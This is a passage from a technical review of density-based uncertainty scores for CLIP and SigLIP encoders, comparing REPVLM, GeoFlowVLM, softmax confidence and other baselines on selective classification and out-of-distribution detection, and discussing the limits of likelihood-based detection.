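| ImageNet-Sketch | DataComp | 0.646 | 0.623 | 0.662 | 0.502 | 0.591 |
| | LAION | 0.618 | 0.697 | 0.671 | 0.434 | 0.513 |

REPVLM still leads on renditions, but on ObjectNet it falls behind whitened CLIP with DataComp and behind conformity with LAION. Conformity's lead on ObjectNet is 5.6 points, or about 280 more correct labels among the 5,000 remaining images. On sketches with LAION, conformity leads by 8 points, and REPVLM ties with MC dropout (0.614). Both of conformity's leads are too large to be due to chance.

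Ju and colleagues attribute REPVLM's narrower margin to LAION's messiness, but conformity does better with LAION than with Conceptual Captions on all four test sets. The encoder was also trained on LAION. If the score measured what was in the encoder's training data, LAION should be the best proxy, but it is REPVLM's worst proxy for sketches.

### A larger CLIP model

With ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP model, REPVLM does perform best on sketches. Where a score depends on the proxy, the three figures are for Conceptual Captions, DataComp and LAION, in that order.

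| Test set | REPVLM | Conformity | Embedding norm | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 0.885, 0.865, 0.877 | 0.877, 0.847, 0.869 | 0.845 | 0.815 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.965, 0.957, 0.960 | 0.960, 0.940, 0.956 | 0.962 | 0.905 |
| ObjectNet | 0.879, 0.857, 0.865 | 0.871, 0.826, 0.839 | 0.878 | 0.775 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.855, 0.840, 0.836 | 0.812, 0.802, 0.827 | 0.824 | 0.726 |

REPVLM's advantage nearly disappears on the other two shifted sets, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. The embedding norm beats it on both with the DataComp and LAION proxies, and trails it by 0.3 points or less with Conceptual Captions. REPVLM therefore has its large lead on renditions with the small model, and its lead on sketches with the larger one.

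The norm is not a safe replacement, though. On renditions it was the worst of the seven scores with the small model and nearly the best with the larger one. The theory does not predict this change, so a user would have to test the norm on labelled images for each new encoder.

Whitened CLIP drops to 0.532 on sketches with the larger model, and its accuracy falls at almost every step. This result is suspicious because the method depends on the proxy's mean and covariance, yet its figures with this model are identical to three decimals for all three proxies on all six test sets. With the small model, they differ. The same fit may have been used for all three columns, in which case the poor results reflect that fit rather than the method.

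The two models, three shifted test sets and three proxies give 18 comparisons. REPVLM beats MC dropout and ProbVLM in all 18, although once by only 0.4 points. It comes first among all seven methods in nine. The abstract claims that REPVLM significantly outperforms existing baselines. That holds fairly well against the two methods designed to measure epistemic uncertainty, but not against the simple geometric scores.

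### What a Spearman correlation of 1.000 means

REPVLM has a Spearman correlation of 1.000 on all three shifted test sets with every proxy, for both CLIP models. It is the only method to do so with the small model. The correlation is between ten rejection levels and the accuracy at each level, so 1.000 means that accuracy rose every time more images were rejected, however small the rise. Ju and colleagues describe the overall result as a "near-perfect correlation between uncertainty and prediction error", but it doesn't show that the individual images with high uncertainty were nearly always mislabelled.

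On sketches with the Conceptual Captions proxy, six of the seven scores reach a correlation of 1.000, but their Acc@90 ranges from 0.606 for ProbVLM to 0.672 for conformity. MC dropout and conformity are both among the six, yet MC dropout leaves almost 300 more wrong labels than conformity among the 5,089 remaining sketches.

On a large test set, even a score that barely detects errors can easily get a perfect correlation. Suppose CLIP labels two thirds of 50,000 images correctly, and a score separates wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.55. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, accuracy rises from 67% to about 73% over the nine steps. Each step is small, but every point is based on thousands of images, so chance rarely turns a rise into a fall, and the correlation will usually be 1.000 or very close to it.

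An average correlation can also hide disagreement between runs. On ObjectNet with the small model, MC dropout's average is 0.743 with a standard deviation of 0.472. Four runs near 0.98 and one near −0.2 would produce those figures. In that case, dropout would usually rank the errors in the right direction but occasionally reverse them.

A negative correlation is still a useful warning, as with the Gaussian mixture on sketches. The accuracy before rejection and the AUROC for detecting errors would be more informative for comparing two scores that both work, but neither Uppsala paper includes a table of them.

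### GeoFlowVLM's later comparison

Nautiyal and colleagues compared GeoFlowVLM with REPVLM and ProbVLM on five test sets, using a still larger CLIP model (ViT-H/14) and a large SigLIP model. With 10,000 images per set, each Acc@90 rests on 1,000 images. The ObjectNet figures can't be compared with Ju and colleagues', because there are fewer labels to choose from here. These are six of the ten results:

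| Test set and encoder | REPVLM | GeoFlowVLM | ProbVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, CLIP | 0.823 | 0.839 | 0.812 |
| ObjectNet, CLIP | 0.843 | 0.849 | 0.732 |
| ImageNet-1K, SigLIP | 0.797 | 0.810 | 0.835 |
| ImageNet-R, SigLIP | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.967 |
| Food-101, SigLIP | 0.960 | 0.962 | 0.972 |
| ObjectNet, SigLIP | 0.807 | 0.826 | 0.673 |

GeoFlowVLM beats REPVLM in all ten settings, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. The random choice of 1,000 images alone produces a standard error of 1.2 points at an accuracy of about 84%, so several of the gaps mean little by themselves. Their consistent direction is better evidence, although the ten results are not independent because the two encoders share test images.

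ProbVLM comes first in three settings, including ImageNet-1K and Food-101 with SigLIP. It never comes first on ImageNet-R or ObjectNet, and on ObjectNet it is more than 10 points behind both density methods. Its results vary the most between seeds in every setting.

GeoFlowVLM is the only one of the three methods with a positive Spearman correlation in every case. With SigLIP, REPVLM's correlation is negative on ImageNet-1K and ProbVLM's is negative on ObjectNet. GeoFlowVLM's correlations with SigLIP are weaker on ImageNet-1K (0.675) and Food-101 (0.692). On Food-101, REPVLM has a higher correlation than GeoFlowVLM (0.755) but a slightly lower Acc@90.

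This comparison leaves out ImageNet-Sketch, the set on which REPVLM did worst with the small CLIP model. Like the OOD test, it omits conformity and the embedding norm, so GeoFlowVLM's gains over REPVLM don't show that it beats the simple scores.

REPVLM looks weaker here than in its own paper. Its Acc@90 on ImageNet-1K was 0.885 there with ViT-L/14 and is 0.823 here with ViT-H/14, although larger CLIP models usually label more images correctly. Both experiments drew the proxy from Conceptual Captions. The encoder, the batch size and the settings for computing the density all differed, so the cause is unclear, and an Acc@90 measured with one encoder does not reliably predict the Acc@90 with another.

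### The part played by the predicted label

When used to find mistakes, both density methods include a text term for the predicted class. The OOD tests left this term out, so a good result on either task doesn't imply a good result on the other.

The text term can improve accuracy even if it contains no information about individual images. Suppose CLIP answers "teapot" and "Walker hound" equally often, and is right 90% of the time when it answers "teapot" and 60% of the time when it answers "Walker hound". If a score rates every "Walker hound" answer as more uncertain than every "teapot" answer, rejecting the more uncertain half of the images raises accuracy on the rest from 75% to 90%.

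Nautiyal and colleagues' timing experiment also shows how much the text term contributes to GeoFlowVLM. In one run on ImageNet-1K with CLIP, GeoFlowVLM's Acc@90 was 0.814 with the image term alone and 0.836 with the full score. REPVLM's combined score had an Acc@90 of 0.822 in the same experiment. Without the text term, GeoFlowVLM would therefore have scored lower than REPVLM, even though its image density fits held-out images better.

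There is no such breakdown for REPVLM. Ju and colleagues also don't say whether they gave conformity, the embedding norm and the other simple scores a text term in their comparison. If the simple scores had no text term, part of REPVLM's advantage could come from information they lacked.

### The missing softmax baseline

The highest softmax probability serves as a classifier's confidence in each label it predicts. This score needs no extra computation and is the obvious baseline, but neither Uppsala paper includes it in its tables.

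Lafon and colleagues tested the top label's probability as a score, using a CLIP ViT-B/32 on 13 labelled image datasets. They call the score MCM, after Ming and colleagues' OOD detector, but compute it at the temperature CLIP learned in training, not at 1. It separated wrong predictions from correct ones with an average AUROC of 0.818. Entropy (0.802) and a refinement called Doctor (0.816), which are more elaborate formulas based on the same probabilities, did no better. BayesVLM reached 0.842.

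On ImageNet-1K, the softmax had an AUROC of 0.808, and CLIP's accuracy was 62.0%. If the confidences of right and wrong labels follow bell curves of equal width, these figures imply an Acc@90 of about 95%. By the same calculation, REPVLM's Acc@90 of 73.3%, up from a starting accuracy of about two thirds, corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.55.

This is a rough estimate, because the two teams probably used differently trained versions of the model and real confidences don't follow bell curves exactly. But only a very large error would close a gap of more than 20 points. For a user who wants to catch CLIP's mistakes on ordinary photographs, the softmax is almost certainly the best place to start.

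This is because many mistakes on photographs are confusions between similar classes. Lafon and colleagues show a container ship that CLIP labelled an ocean liner and a mailbox it labelled a birdhouse. A photograph of a container ship is an ordinary image, so its density does not indicate an error. The softmax does compare the candidate labels, but it missed these two errors as well.

Their own method, ViLU, learns to recognise such confusions. It gives a small network three vectors: the image embedding, the text embedding of the predicted label, and a weighted average of all the candidate labels' embeddings, in which labels relevant to the image count more. The network then learns from examples of right and wrong labels to predict whether CLIP has made a mistake. Mistakes are rarer than correct labels on most sets, so training gives them a weight of

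$$w = \log\left(1 + \frac{\text{number of right labels}}{\text{number of wrong labels}}\right)$$

which is 2.3 if CLIP labels 90% of the images correctly and 0.69 if it labels half of them correctly. With labelled training images from each collection, ViLU's average AUROC is 0.932.

Removing parts of ViLU gives an idea of what a score based on the image alone can achieve. These are the AUROCs for three test sets, the last of which matches images with captions instead of class names:

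| Information used | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K | CC12M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.964 | 0.787 | 0.740 |
| Image and predicted label | 0.979 | 0.888 | 0.889 |
| Image, predicted label and all candidates | 0.983 | 0.895 | 0.952 |
| Softmax probability | 0.899 | 0.808 | 0.888 |

On ImageNet-1K, a network trained to find CLIP's mistakes from the image embedding does slightly worse than the softmax. An image density is unlikely to do better, because it is also computed from the image embedding and is trained without labels for right and wrong predictions. Adding the predicted label to the network's input raises its AUROC by 10 points, which fits with the gain GeoFlowVLM gets from its text term.

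REPVLM uses no labelled images, so comparing it with the fully trained ViLU would be unfair. Lafon and colleagues also trained a version of ViLU only on CC12M, a collection of captioned web images, and tested it on other datasets. Its average FPR95 was 68.6%, compared with 70.5% for the softmax. They write that it beats the softmax on all 12 test sets, but in their figures it does worse on four: CIFAR-10, Food-101, textures and cars. Most of the average gain comes from Caltech101, and on the other 11 sets the improvement averages 0.3 points. A score trained only on web data can evidently do little better than the softmax.

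The scores could perform differently on renditions, sketches and unusual views, which Lafon and colleagues didn't test. The softmax was weak on EuroSAT, with an AUROC of 0.641, and they warn that it becomes unreliable where CLIP's accuracy is low. CLIP is less accurate on sketches than on photographs. But in Lin and colleagues' tests of ICPE, the softmax still found mistakes fairly well on corrupted and naturally difficult photographs.

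Density might also supplement the softmax instead of replacing it. If two sketches both get a confidence of 90% but one lies in a much sparser region, the model may be more likely to have misclassified that one. Ju and colleagues could test this with the embeddings they already have, by grouping images of equal confidence and checking whether density separates correct from incorrect predictions within each group.

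### Cost

Ju and colleagues count the arithmetic operations that three methods use per image, including those of the encoder, which uses 9.25 billion on its own. The total is 9.80 billion for REPVLM with five time steps and 10.35 billion for ProbVLM with ten dropout passes, both far below the 92.50 billion for MC dropout.

By this count REPVLM is slightly cheaper than ProbVLM. Nautiyal and colleagues measured the actual time per image on a graphics processor, without the encoder, and found the opposite by a wide margin:

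| Score | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|
| ProbVLM | 0.014 |
| REPVLM | 0.24 |
| GeoFlowVLM, standard settings | 0.69 |
| GeoFlowVLM, fast settings | 0.17 |

REPVLM takes about 17 times as long as ProbVLM, partly because it was set to use ten time steps instead of five, with five random probes at each. The operation count also seems to include only the network's forward passes, not the extra computation REPVLM needs to differentiate the network at every step to find the divergence.

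GeoFlowVLM's fast settings halve the number of network evaluations and use one random probe instead of four. Its Acc@90 on ImageNet-1K was 0.837 with these settings and 0.836 without them, so the extra precision did not improve the ranking.

These differences hardly matter for most users, because the encoder accounts for most of the computation (94% of REPVLM's total, by Ju and colleagues' count). Only MC dropout needs enough computation to rule out many uses. The flows are worth using only if their results justify the training, which took 400,000 steps for REPVLM and 600,000 for GeoFlowVLM. Conformity needs only an average over the reference embeddings and about a thousand operations per image, and the softmax confidence is available as soon as CLIP has chosen a label.

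## Where low density and ignorance come apart

The flow-based scores are worth computing only if low embedding density indicates high epistemic uncertainty in the encoder, but with some encoders it doesn't even indicate where errors occur.

### A different encoder

Ju and colleagues repeated their selective-classification tests with a SigLIP model and got these results on ImageNet-1K. Scores that depend on the proxy dataset have three figures, for Conceptual Captions, DataComp and LAION, in that order.

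| Score | Acc@90 | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| REPVLM | 0.789, 0.779, 0.783 | −0.693, 0.573, −0.290 |
| Conformity | 0.771, 0.818, 0.802 | −0.952, 0.964, 0.939 |
| Whitened CLIP | 0.687, 0.794, 0.680 | −1.000, −0.234, −1.000 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.688, 0.667, 0.672 | −1.000, −1.000, −1.000 |
| ProbVLM | 0.745, 0.802, 0.749 | −1.000, 0.605, −1.000 |
| MC dropout | 0.772 | −0.770 |
| Embedding norm | 0.863 | 1.000 |

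REPVLM's correlation is negative with two of the three proxies, and the embedding norm is the only score whose accuracy rises at every step.

In the table, ProbVLM's accuracy fell at every step and ended at 0.749 with LAION, while the norm's rose at every step and ended at 0.863, so the model must have labelled between 74.9% and 86.3% of the photographs correctly before any were rejected. Rejecting nine images in ten with REPVLM therefore raises accuracy by at most 4 points and may well lower it. REPVLM's final accuracies differ by only one point across the proxies, although its correlations range from −0.693 to 0.573. Nearly flat curves would explain this, and would mean that the density carries almost no information about errors on these photographs.

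On the shifted test sets REPVLM still works, with correlations of at least 0.998. The Acc@90 figures were:

| Test set | REPVLM | Conformity | Embedding norm | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 0.920, 0.914, 0.884 | 0.818, 0.822, 0.844 | 0.891 | 0.691 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.961, 0.970, 0.971 | 0.920, 0.951, 0.953 | 0.971 | 0.943 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.834, 0.779, 0.796 | 0.699, 0.743, 0.728 | 0.798 | 0.728 |

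REPVLM outperforms conformity in all nine comparisons, but it outperforms the embedding norm in only three and ties it in one. The norm isn't a safe default either, since its correlation on CIFAR-100 is −0.588.

Ju and colleagues attribute the failure on ordinary photographs to SigLIP's training. Newer versions of SigLIP combine the sigmoid loss with other objectives, such as self-distillation (a network learns to match the outputs of a copy of itself) and local feature extraction. In their explanation, the extra objectives add texture to the embedding, so a photograph can land in a sparse region because of its surface detail rather than its subject. The checkpoint they name is SigLIP 2, one of the newer versions, although their list of encoders cites the original SigLIP.

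However, Nautiyal and colleagues found a similar weakness in REPVLM and GeoFlowVLM with the original SigLIP, which was trained with the sigmoid loss alone. The extra objectives may make the weakness worse, but they can't be the whole cause. ProbVLM did not weaken in the same way, so Nautiyal and colleagues suspect the image density, which both flow-based scores contain.

Either the sigmoid loss or SigLIP's private training data could be responsible. The CLIP and SigLIP models in these tests differ in both, so the results can't separate the two effects. Training two encoders on the same images, one with each loss, would show which one is responsible.

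The texture explanation also doesn't fit the results on the shifted sets well. Ju and colleagues argue that density still works on these sets because the images are unusual in both meaning and texture. That would explain why a sketch scores higher than a photograph, but the test ranks sketches only against other sketches.

### A different reference collection

The choice of proxy dataset can reverse conformity's results on ImageNet-1K with SigLIP 2. Only the mean embedding changes between proxy datasets, while the encoder, test images and formula stay the same. Accuracy rises at nearly every step with DataComp's mean (0.964) but falls at nearly every step with the mean from Conceptual Captions (−0.952).

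With CLIP, the results for other scores also depend heavily on the proxy dataset. On sketches with the small CLIP model, ProbVLM's average correlation drops from 1.000 with Conceptual Captions to 0.035 with LAION. With the larger CLIP model, the Gaussian mixture's correlation on ImageNet-1K is 0.503, −0.942 and 0.833 for the three proxies.

REPVLM is much steadier. With both CLIP models, its correlation is at least 0.988, and changing the proxy moves its Acc@90 by less than 5 points on every test set. With SigLIP 2, however, its Acc@90 on CIFAR-100 ranges from 0.697 to 0.787.

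As on sketches with the small CLIP model, the best proxy is usually not drawn from the encoder's own training data. Across the two CLIP models and six test sets, REPVLM has a higher Acc@90 with Conceptual Captions than with LAION in 11 of 12 comparisons. Ju and colleagues blame LAION's messiness, which is plausible. But if cleanliness matters more than a match with the training data, the score may partly measure how closely an image resembles a clean, well-captioned photograph, which can be useful to know but isn't the same as what the encoder has learned.

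The choice of proxy matters most for specialised models. Ju and colleagues state that these need proxies from their own domain, but neither Uppsala paper tests one. Suppose X-rays make up one in 100,000 images in a web proxy, and a hospital replaces it with a collection in which they make up one in ten. If the X-rays spread over the same region in both, the density there rises ten-thousandfold and every X-ray's uncertainty score falls by 9.2, even though the encoder is unchanged.

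For a medical encoder trained on X-rays, the hospital's proxy is clearly the better choice, because the web proxy would make nearly every scan look unfamiliar. But the hospital's proxy could be dangerous for a general CLIP model that has seen few X-rays, since the low scores would wrongly suggest that the model is familiar with them. A proxy from a single hospital could also make scans from another hospital's machine look unfamiliar, even if the encoder's training data included thousands of them.

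Before choosing a proxy, the user therefore needs to know what data the encoder was trained on, but developers often keep that information private.

### Rare inputs that the model understands

An input can also be easy for the model even when it is rare in a perfectly representative proxy. A model may learn to recognise a distinctive animal from a few hundred examples but still confuse two common dog breeds after a million.

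GeoFlowVLM's text term tends to be higher for class names that are rare in the reference captions, with a Spearman correlation of −0.588 between the term and name frequency. The squared correlation is 0.35, so name frequency accounts for about a third of the variation in the ranks. Nautiyal and colleagues caution that the count of a name is only a rough measure of support. The score works on embeddings, so a class can be well supported by captions that never use its exact name.

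The correlation doesn't prove that the score is wrong about rare names, because CLIP may make more mistakes with them. Names that are rare in a million captions are probably also rare in the two billion that CLIP learned from. Adding the text term raised GeoFlowVLM's Acc@90 on ImageNet-1K, which suggests that the term contains some information about errors. Nautiyal and colleagues don't report the better test, which would be to compare classes that CLIP labels equally well and check whether the rare names among them still get higher scores.

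Flagging rare inputs can be unfair when the inputs show people. Ju and colleagues warn that density "conflates rarity with model ignorance" and that a filter may flag underrepresented groups along with genuine outliers. They suggest human review and measuring the filter's effect on each subgroup.

Filtering by density can remove a much larger share of a small group's images than of a large group's. Suppose 95% of the wedding photographs in a collection show one tradition and 5% show another, and that each group spreads over a region of the same size. The smaller group's density is a nineteenth of the larger group's, so its scores are higher by $\log 19 = 2.94$. If scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, a filter that removes the highest-scoring 5% of the collection deletes about 51% of the smaller group's photographs and 2.6% of the larger group's.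 All the deleted photographs could be sharp, correctly captioned pictures that the encoder represents well.

Filtering before training would make this worse over time. The remaining images would include half as many photographs of the smaller group, so a model trained on those images might actually learn less about that group than its predecessor did.

### Unfamiliar data with high density

Unfamiliar inputs can also score as familiar, an error with a longer history than the reverse. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow model called Glow on the pixels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured the density it assigned to new CIFAR-10 images and to photographs of house numbers.

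The results give density in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher density. The new CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the images of house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the house numbers averaged about 3,300 fewer bits per image, even though the model had not been trained on them.

The same error occurred in two other kinds of generative model. Models trained on clothing gave higher densities to handwritten digits, and models trained on faces gave higher densities to house numbers. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows didn't help. Disagreement between models may still reveal the error. Nalisnick and colleagues cite Choi and Jang, who detect such inputs with an ensemble and a score that penalises differences between its members' likelihoods. The error also occurs in only one direction, since a flow trained on house numbers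 did not give higher densities to CIFAR-10.

The explanation is mostly about variance. If two datasets have the same mean, and $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_p$ are the covariances of the new data and the training data, then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_p[\log p] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\big(\nabla^2 \log p\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_p)\big)$$

The matrix $\nabla^2 \log p$ describes the curvature of the log-density. Near a peak the curvature is negative, so data with a smaller variance than the training data get a higher average density. Nalisnick and colleagues write that the house numbers "sit inside of" CIFAR-10, with about the same mean and less variation. They could raise an image's density by making it greyer, and images of a single flat colour had the highest densities. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) similarly describes the problem as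 most likely when the new data are "simpler" than the training data.

For example, suppose the training data follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 in each of 100 dimensions, and the unfamiliar data have the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.5. Even a model that fits the training data perfectly gives the unfamiliar data an average log-density 37.5 higher than the training data.

The training data hardly ever land near the peak, because in 100 dimensions nearly all of them lie about 10 units from the centre. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) use this to build a different test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. The test flags an input if its log-density is too far above or below the usual value for the training data. In the 100-dimensional example, the unfamiliar data's average log-density is 5.3 standard deviations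 above the usual value, so the test would catch nearly all of them. The researchers report that it detects the unfamiliar sets in several of the hard cases from their earlier work.

### The same reversal among embeddings

This problem can still occur with embeddings, because a narrow collection of embeddings can lie inside the densest part of a broader one. Their fixed length of 1 only prevents an unfamiliar embedding from moving towards the centre of the sphere, as a greyed image moves towards the average pixel values.

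Nautiyal and colleagues measured the average negative log-density per dimension for image embeddings from five sources. Lower values mean higher density. Both flows were trained on CC1M.

| Images | REPVLM, CLIP | GeoFlowVLM, CLIP | REPVLM, SigLIP | GeoFlowVLM, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC1M, held out | −3.49 | −4.01 | −3.59 | −3.83 |
| Flickr30k | −3.35 | −3.90 | −3.57 | −3.82 |
| MS-COCO | −3.38 | −3.91 | −3.55 | −3.80 |
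| CUB-200 (birds) | −3.46 | −4.02 | −3.50 | −3.78 |
| Flowers-102 | −3.51 | −4.04 | −3.52 | −3.79 |

With CLIP, both flows give the flower photographs a higher average density than held-out images from CC1M, and GeoFlowVLM does the same for the birds. Because the embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, a gap of 0.03 nats per dimension amounts to about 30 nats per image. The bird set covers only 50 species and the flower set only 20 classes, which fits the idea of a narrow collection inside a broad one. The reversal does not appear with SigLIP.

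Whether this is a failure depends on what the score is used for. CC1M probably contains many photographs of flowers, and CLIP may represent flowers well, so a low uncertainty score could be right. But a density score would probably do worse than chance at detecting Flowers-102 images as out-of-distribution (OOD) relative to CC1M.

Every AUROC in GeoFlowVLM's OOD test was above 0.5, so none of the five collections as a whole scored as more typical than the web images. The objection from pixel densities therefore still holds in embedding space, but only for narrow collections and parts of others, such as the food photographs that scored as more typical of the web than nearly all web images. A typicality test might catch some of these without retraining, but neither Uppsala paper includes one.

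### A closer fit with worse detection

The same table helps explain why GeoFlowVLM was not a better OOD detector than REPVLM overall, even though it fit held-out CC1M images more closely.

Nautiyal and colleagues point out that detection depends on the contrast in density between familiar and unfamiliar images, not on the density level itself. With CLIP, GeoFlowVLM's density is higher than REPVLM's by 0.52 nats per dimension on held-out CC1M images, which serve as the reference, and by 0.55 on Flickr30k. GeoFlowVLM therefore fits better but has a smaller gap between the two collections, 0.11 compared with REPVLM's 0.14. REPVLM has the larger contrast for all four collections and both encoders, although several of the differences could be due to rounding. The table suggests an explanation but doesn't prove it, because these collections were not part of the OOD test and the spread of the scores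 matters as well as the average.

Training does not prevent this, because both flows learn only from reference images and the loss does not penalise high density on satellite views or badly drawn cats.

Average negative log-density is also only one measure of fit. Nautiyal and colleagues drew random embeddings from the two models' image and text densities, then measured the share of samples that fell in regions occupied by real embeddings and the share of those regions that received a sample. REPVLM's samples were slightly closer to real data, and the two models' shares differed by 0.01 to 0.06.

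Ju and colleagues attribute REPVLM's lead over simpler density scores to its better density estimate. GeoFlowVLM makes that explanation harder to defend. Training a better density model won't necessarily improve OOD detection.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Suppose even the perfect density were available. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that it still wouldn't identify unusual inputs, because density depends on how one chooses to describe them. If an invertible function $f$ turns the description $x$ into a new one, the density becomes

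$$p(f(x)) = \frac{p(x)}{\lvert \det f'(x)\rvert}$$

where the determinant measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$.

Suppose squares have sides of up to one metre, with all lengths equally common. Measured by side length, a square of 0.1 m and one of 0.9 m both have density 1. If we measure the squares by area instead, $f(x) = x^2$ and the stretch is $2x$, so the small square has density $1/0.2 = 5$ and the large one $1/1.8 \approx 0.56$. The large square is now nine times less typical than the small one, even though the squares themselves haven't changed.

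Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data, an invertible change of coordinates should not affect which inputs count as anomalies. They prove that density violates this principle. For nearly any ranking of inputs, some invertible change of coordinates produces a density with that ranking. Another change leaves the overall distribution unchanged but swaps the densities of a typical point and an unusual one. Typicality tests also depend on density, so they have the same weakness.

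Le Lan and Dinh note that the argument applies to learned representations as well as pixels, even to a representation that keeps only the information relevant to the task. Two encoders could keep identical information about an image and still produce embeddings with quite different densities.

A reasonable defense of REPVLM is that the coordinates of a CLIP embedding are not arbitrary, because the model's answers depend on cosine similarities. Rotating the whole sphere preserves the similarities and the densities, but stretching part of it would change both and produce a different model with different answers. On this view, contrastive training supplies the prior knowledge that Le Lan and Dinh say a density method needs.

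I find that only partly convincing for classification, and the reason is easiest to see by counting dimensions.

The embeddings of 100 class names span at most 100 of the 512 dimensions in a small CLIP model. An encoder could move image embeddings in the remaining dimensions without changing any labels, because each image's similarities to the class names would all be scaled by the same factor, but the densities would change. Those dimensions also matter when someone searches with arbitrary sentences, so the reply is stronger in that case.

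Le Lan and Dinh suggest scoring inputs by the ratio of two densities, because the stretch affects both equally and cancels. If a background collection of squares has density $2x$ by side length, the small square's ratio is $1/0.2 = 5$. By area, the background density is 1 everywhere and the ratio is still 5. GeoFlowVLM's aleatoric score is an average of such ratios, so it doesn't depend on the coordinates, but its epistemic score does. However, using a ratio requires choosing a background, which amounts to guessing where unfamiliar inputs will fall.

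### Unfamiliar images that land among familiar ones

A ratio cannot distinguish an unfamiliar image from a familiar one if the encoder maps both to the same features. This problem is called feature collapse, and DDU's training constraints are meant to prevent it.

Suppose two numbers describe each image, and the encoder computes $f = x_1 + 0.01\,x_2$. The training images lie around $(1, 0)$ with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction, so their features have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.1. An image at $(1, 5)$ is 50 standard deviations from the centre of the training data. Its feature is 1.05, which is half a standard deviation from the mean feature, and the feature density there is 88% of the maximum.

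Contrastive training teaches an encoder to separate images with different captions, but it does much less to preserve details that captions don't mention. If every scan in a collection has the caption "chest X-ray", the encoder may place a scan with a rare abnormality among the healthy ones. That would be an exception to the assumption that embedding density follows input density, which Ju and colleagues leave unproven, partly because the encoder is not invertible.

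Feature collapse is the hardest of these objections to answer with a better score, because REPVLM, GeoFlowVLM, conformity and ProbVLM all start from the finished embedding and can't recover what it lacks. Dropout in the full encoder has access to earlier layers, but its results on shifted images were mostly worse than REPVLM's. One way to look for collapse would be to check whether unfamiliar images stand out in earlier layers but not in the final embedding. The Uppsala papers don't do this, so it is unclear from their results how often collapse happens in CLIP.

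An attacker can also cause a collapse on purpose. Small changes to an image can move its embedding a long way, and if the embedding lands in a dense region, a density score will not flag the image. Nalisnick and colleagues mention earlier attacks on generative models that required access to the model. Public encoders and published code make such access easy to get. Neither Uppsala paper tests deliberately altered images, so a low uncertainty score is no evidence that an image from an untrusted source is safe.

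### Models that answer in words

Neither paper tests generative VLMs, and the scores don't transfer to them easily. Many of these models pass a grid of image vectors to a language model instead of a single embedding of length 1, so the geometry behind REPVLM doesn't apply to them.

One could still run a separate CLIP encoder on the same image and compute the density of the image's embedding. That might flag a strange image, but it would measure how typical the embedding is, not the epistemic uncertainty of the model that answers. It would also miss a common kind of mistake, such as when the model describes a nonexistent kettle in an ordinary photograph of a kitchen, because the image itself is typical.
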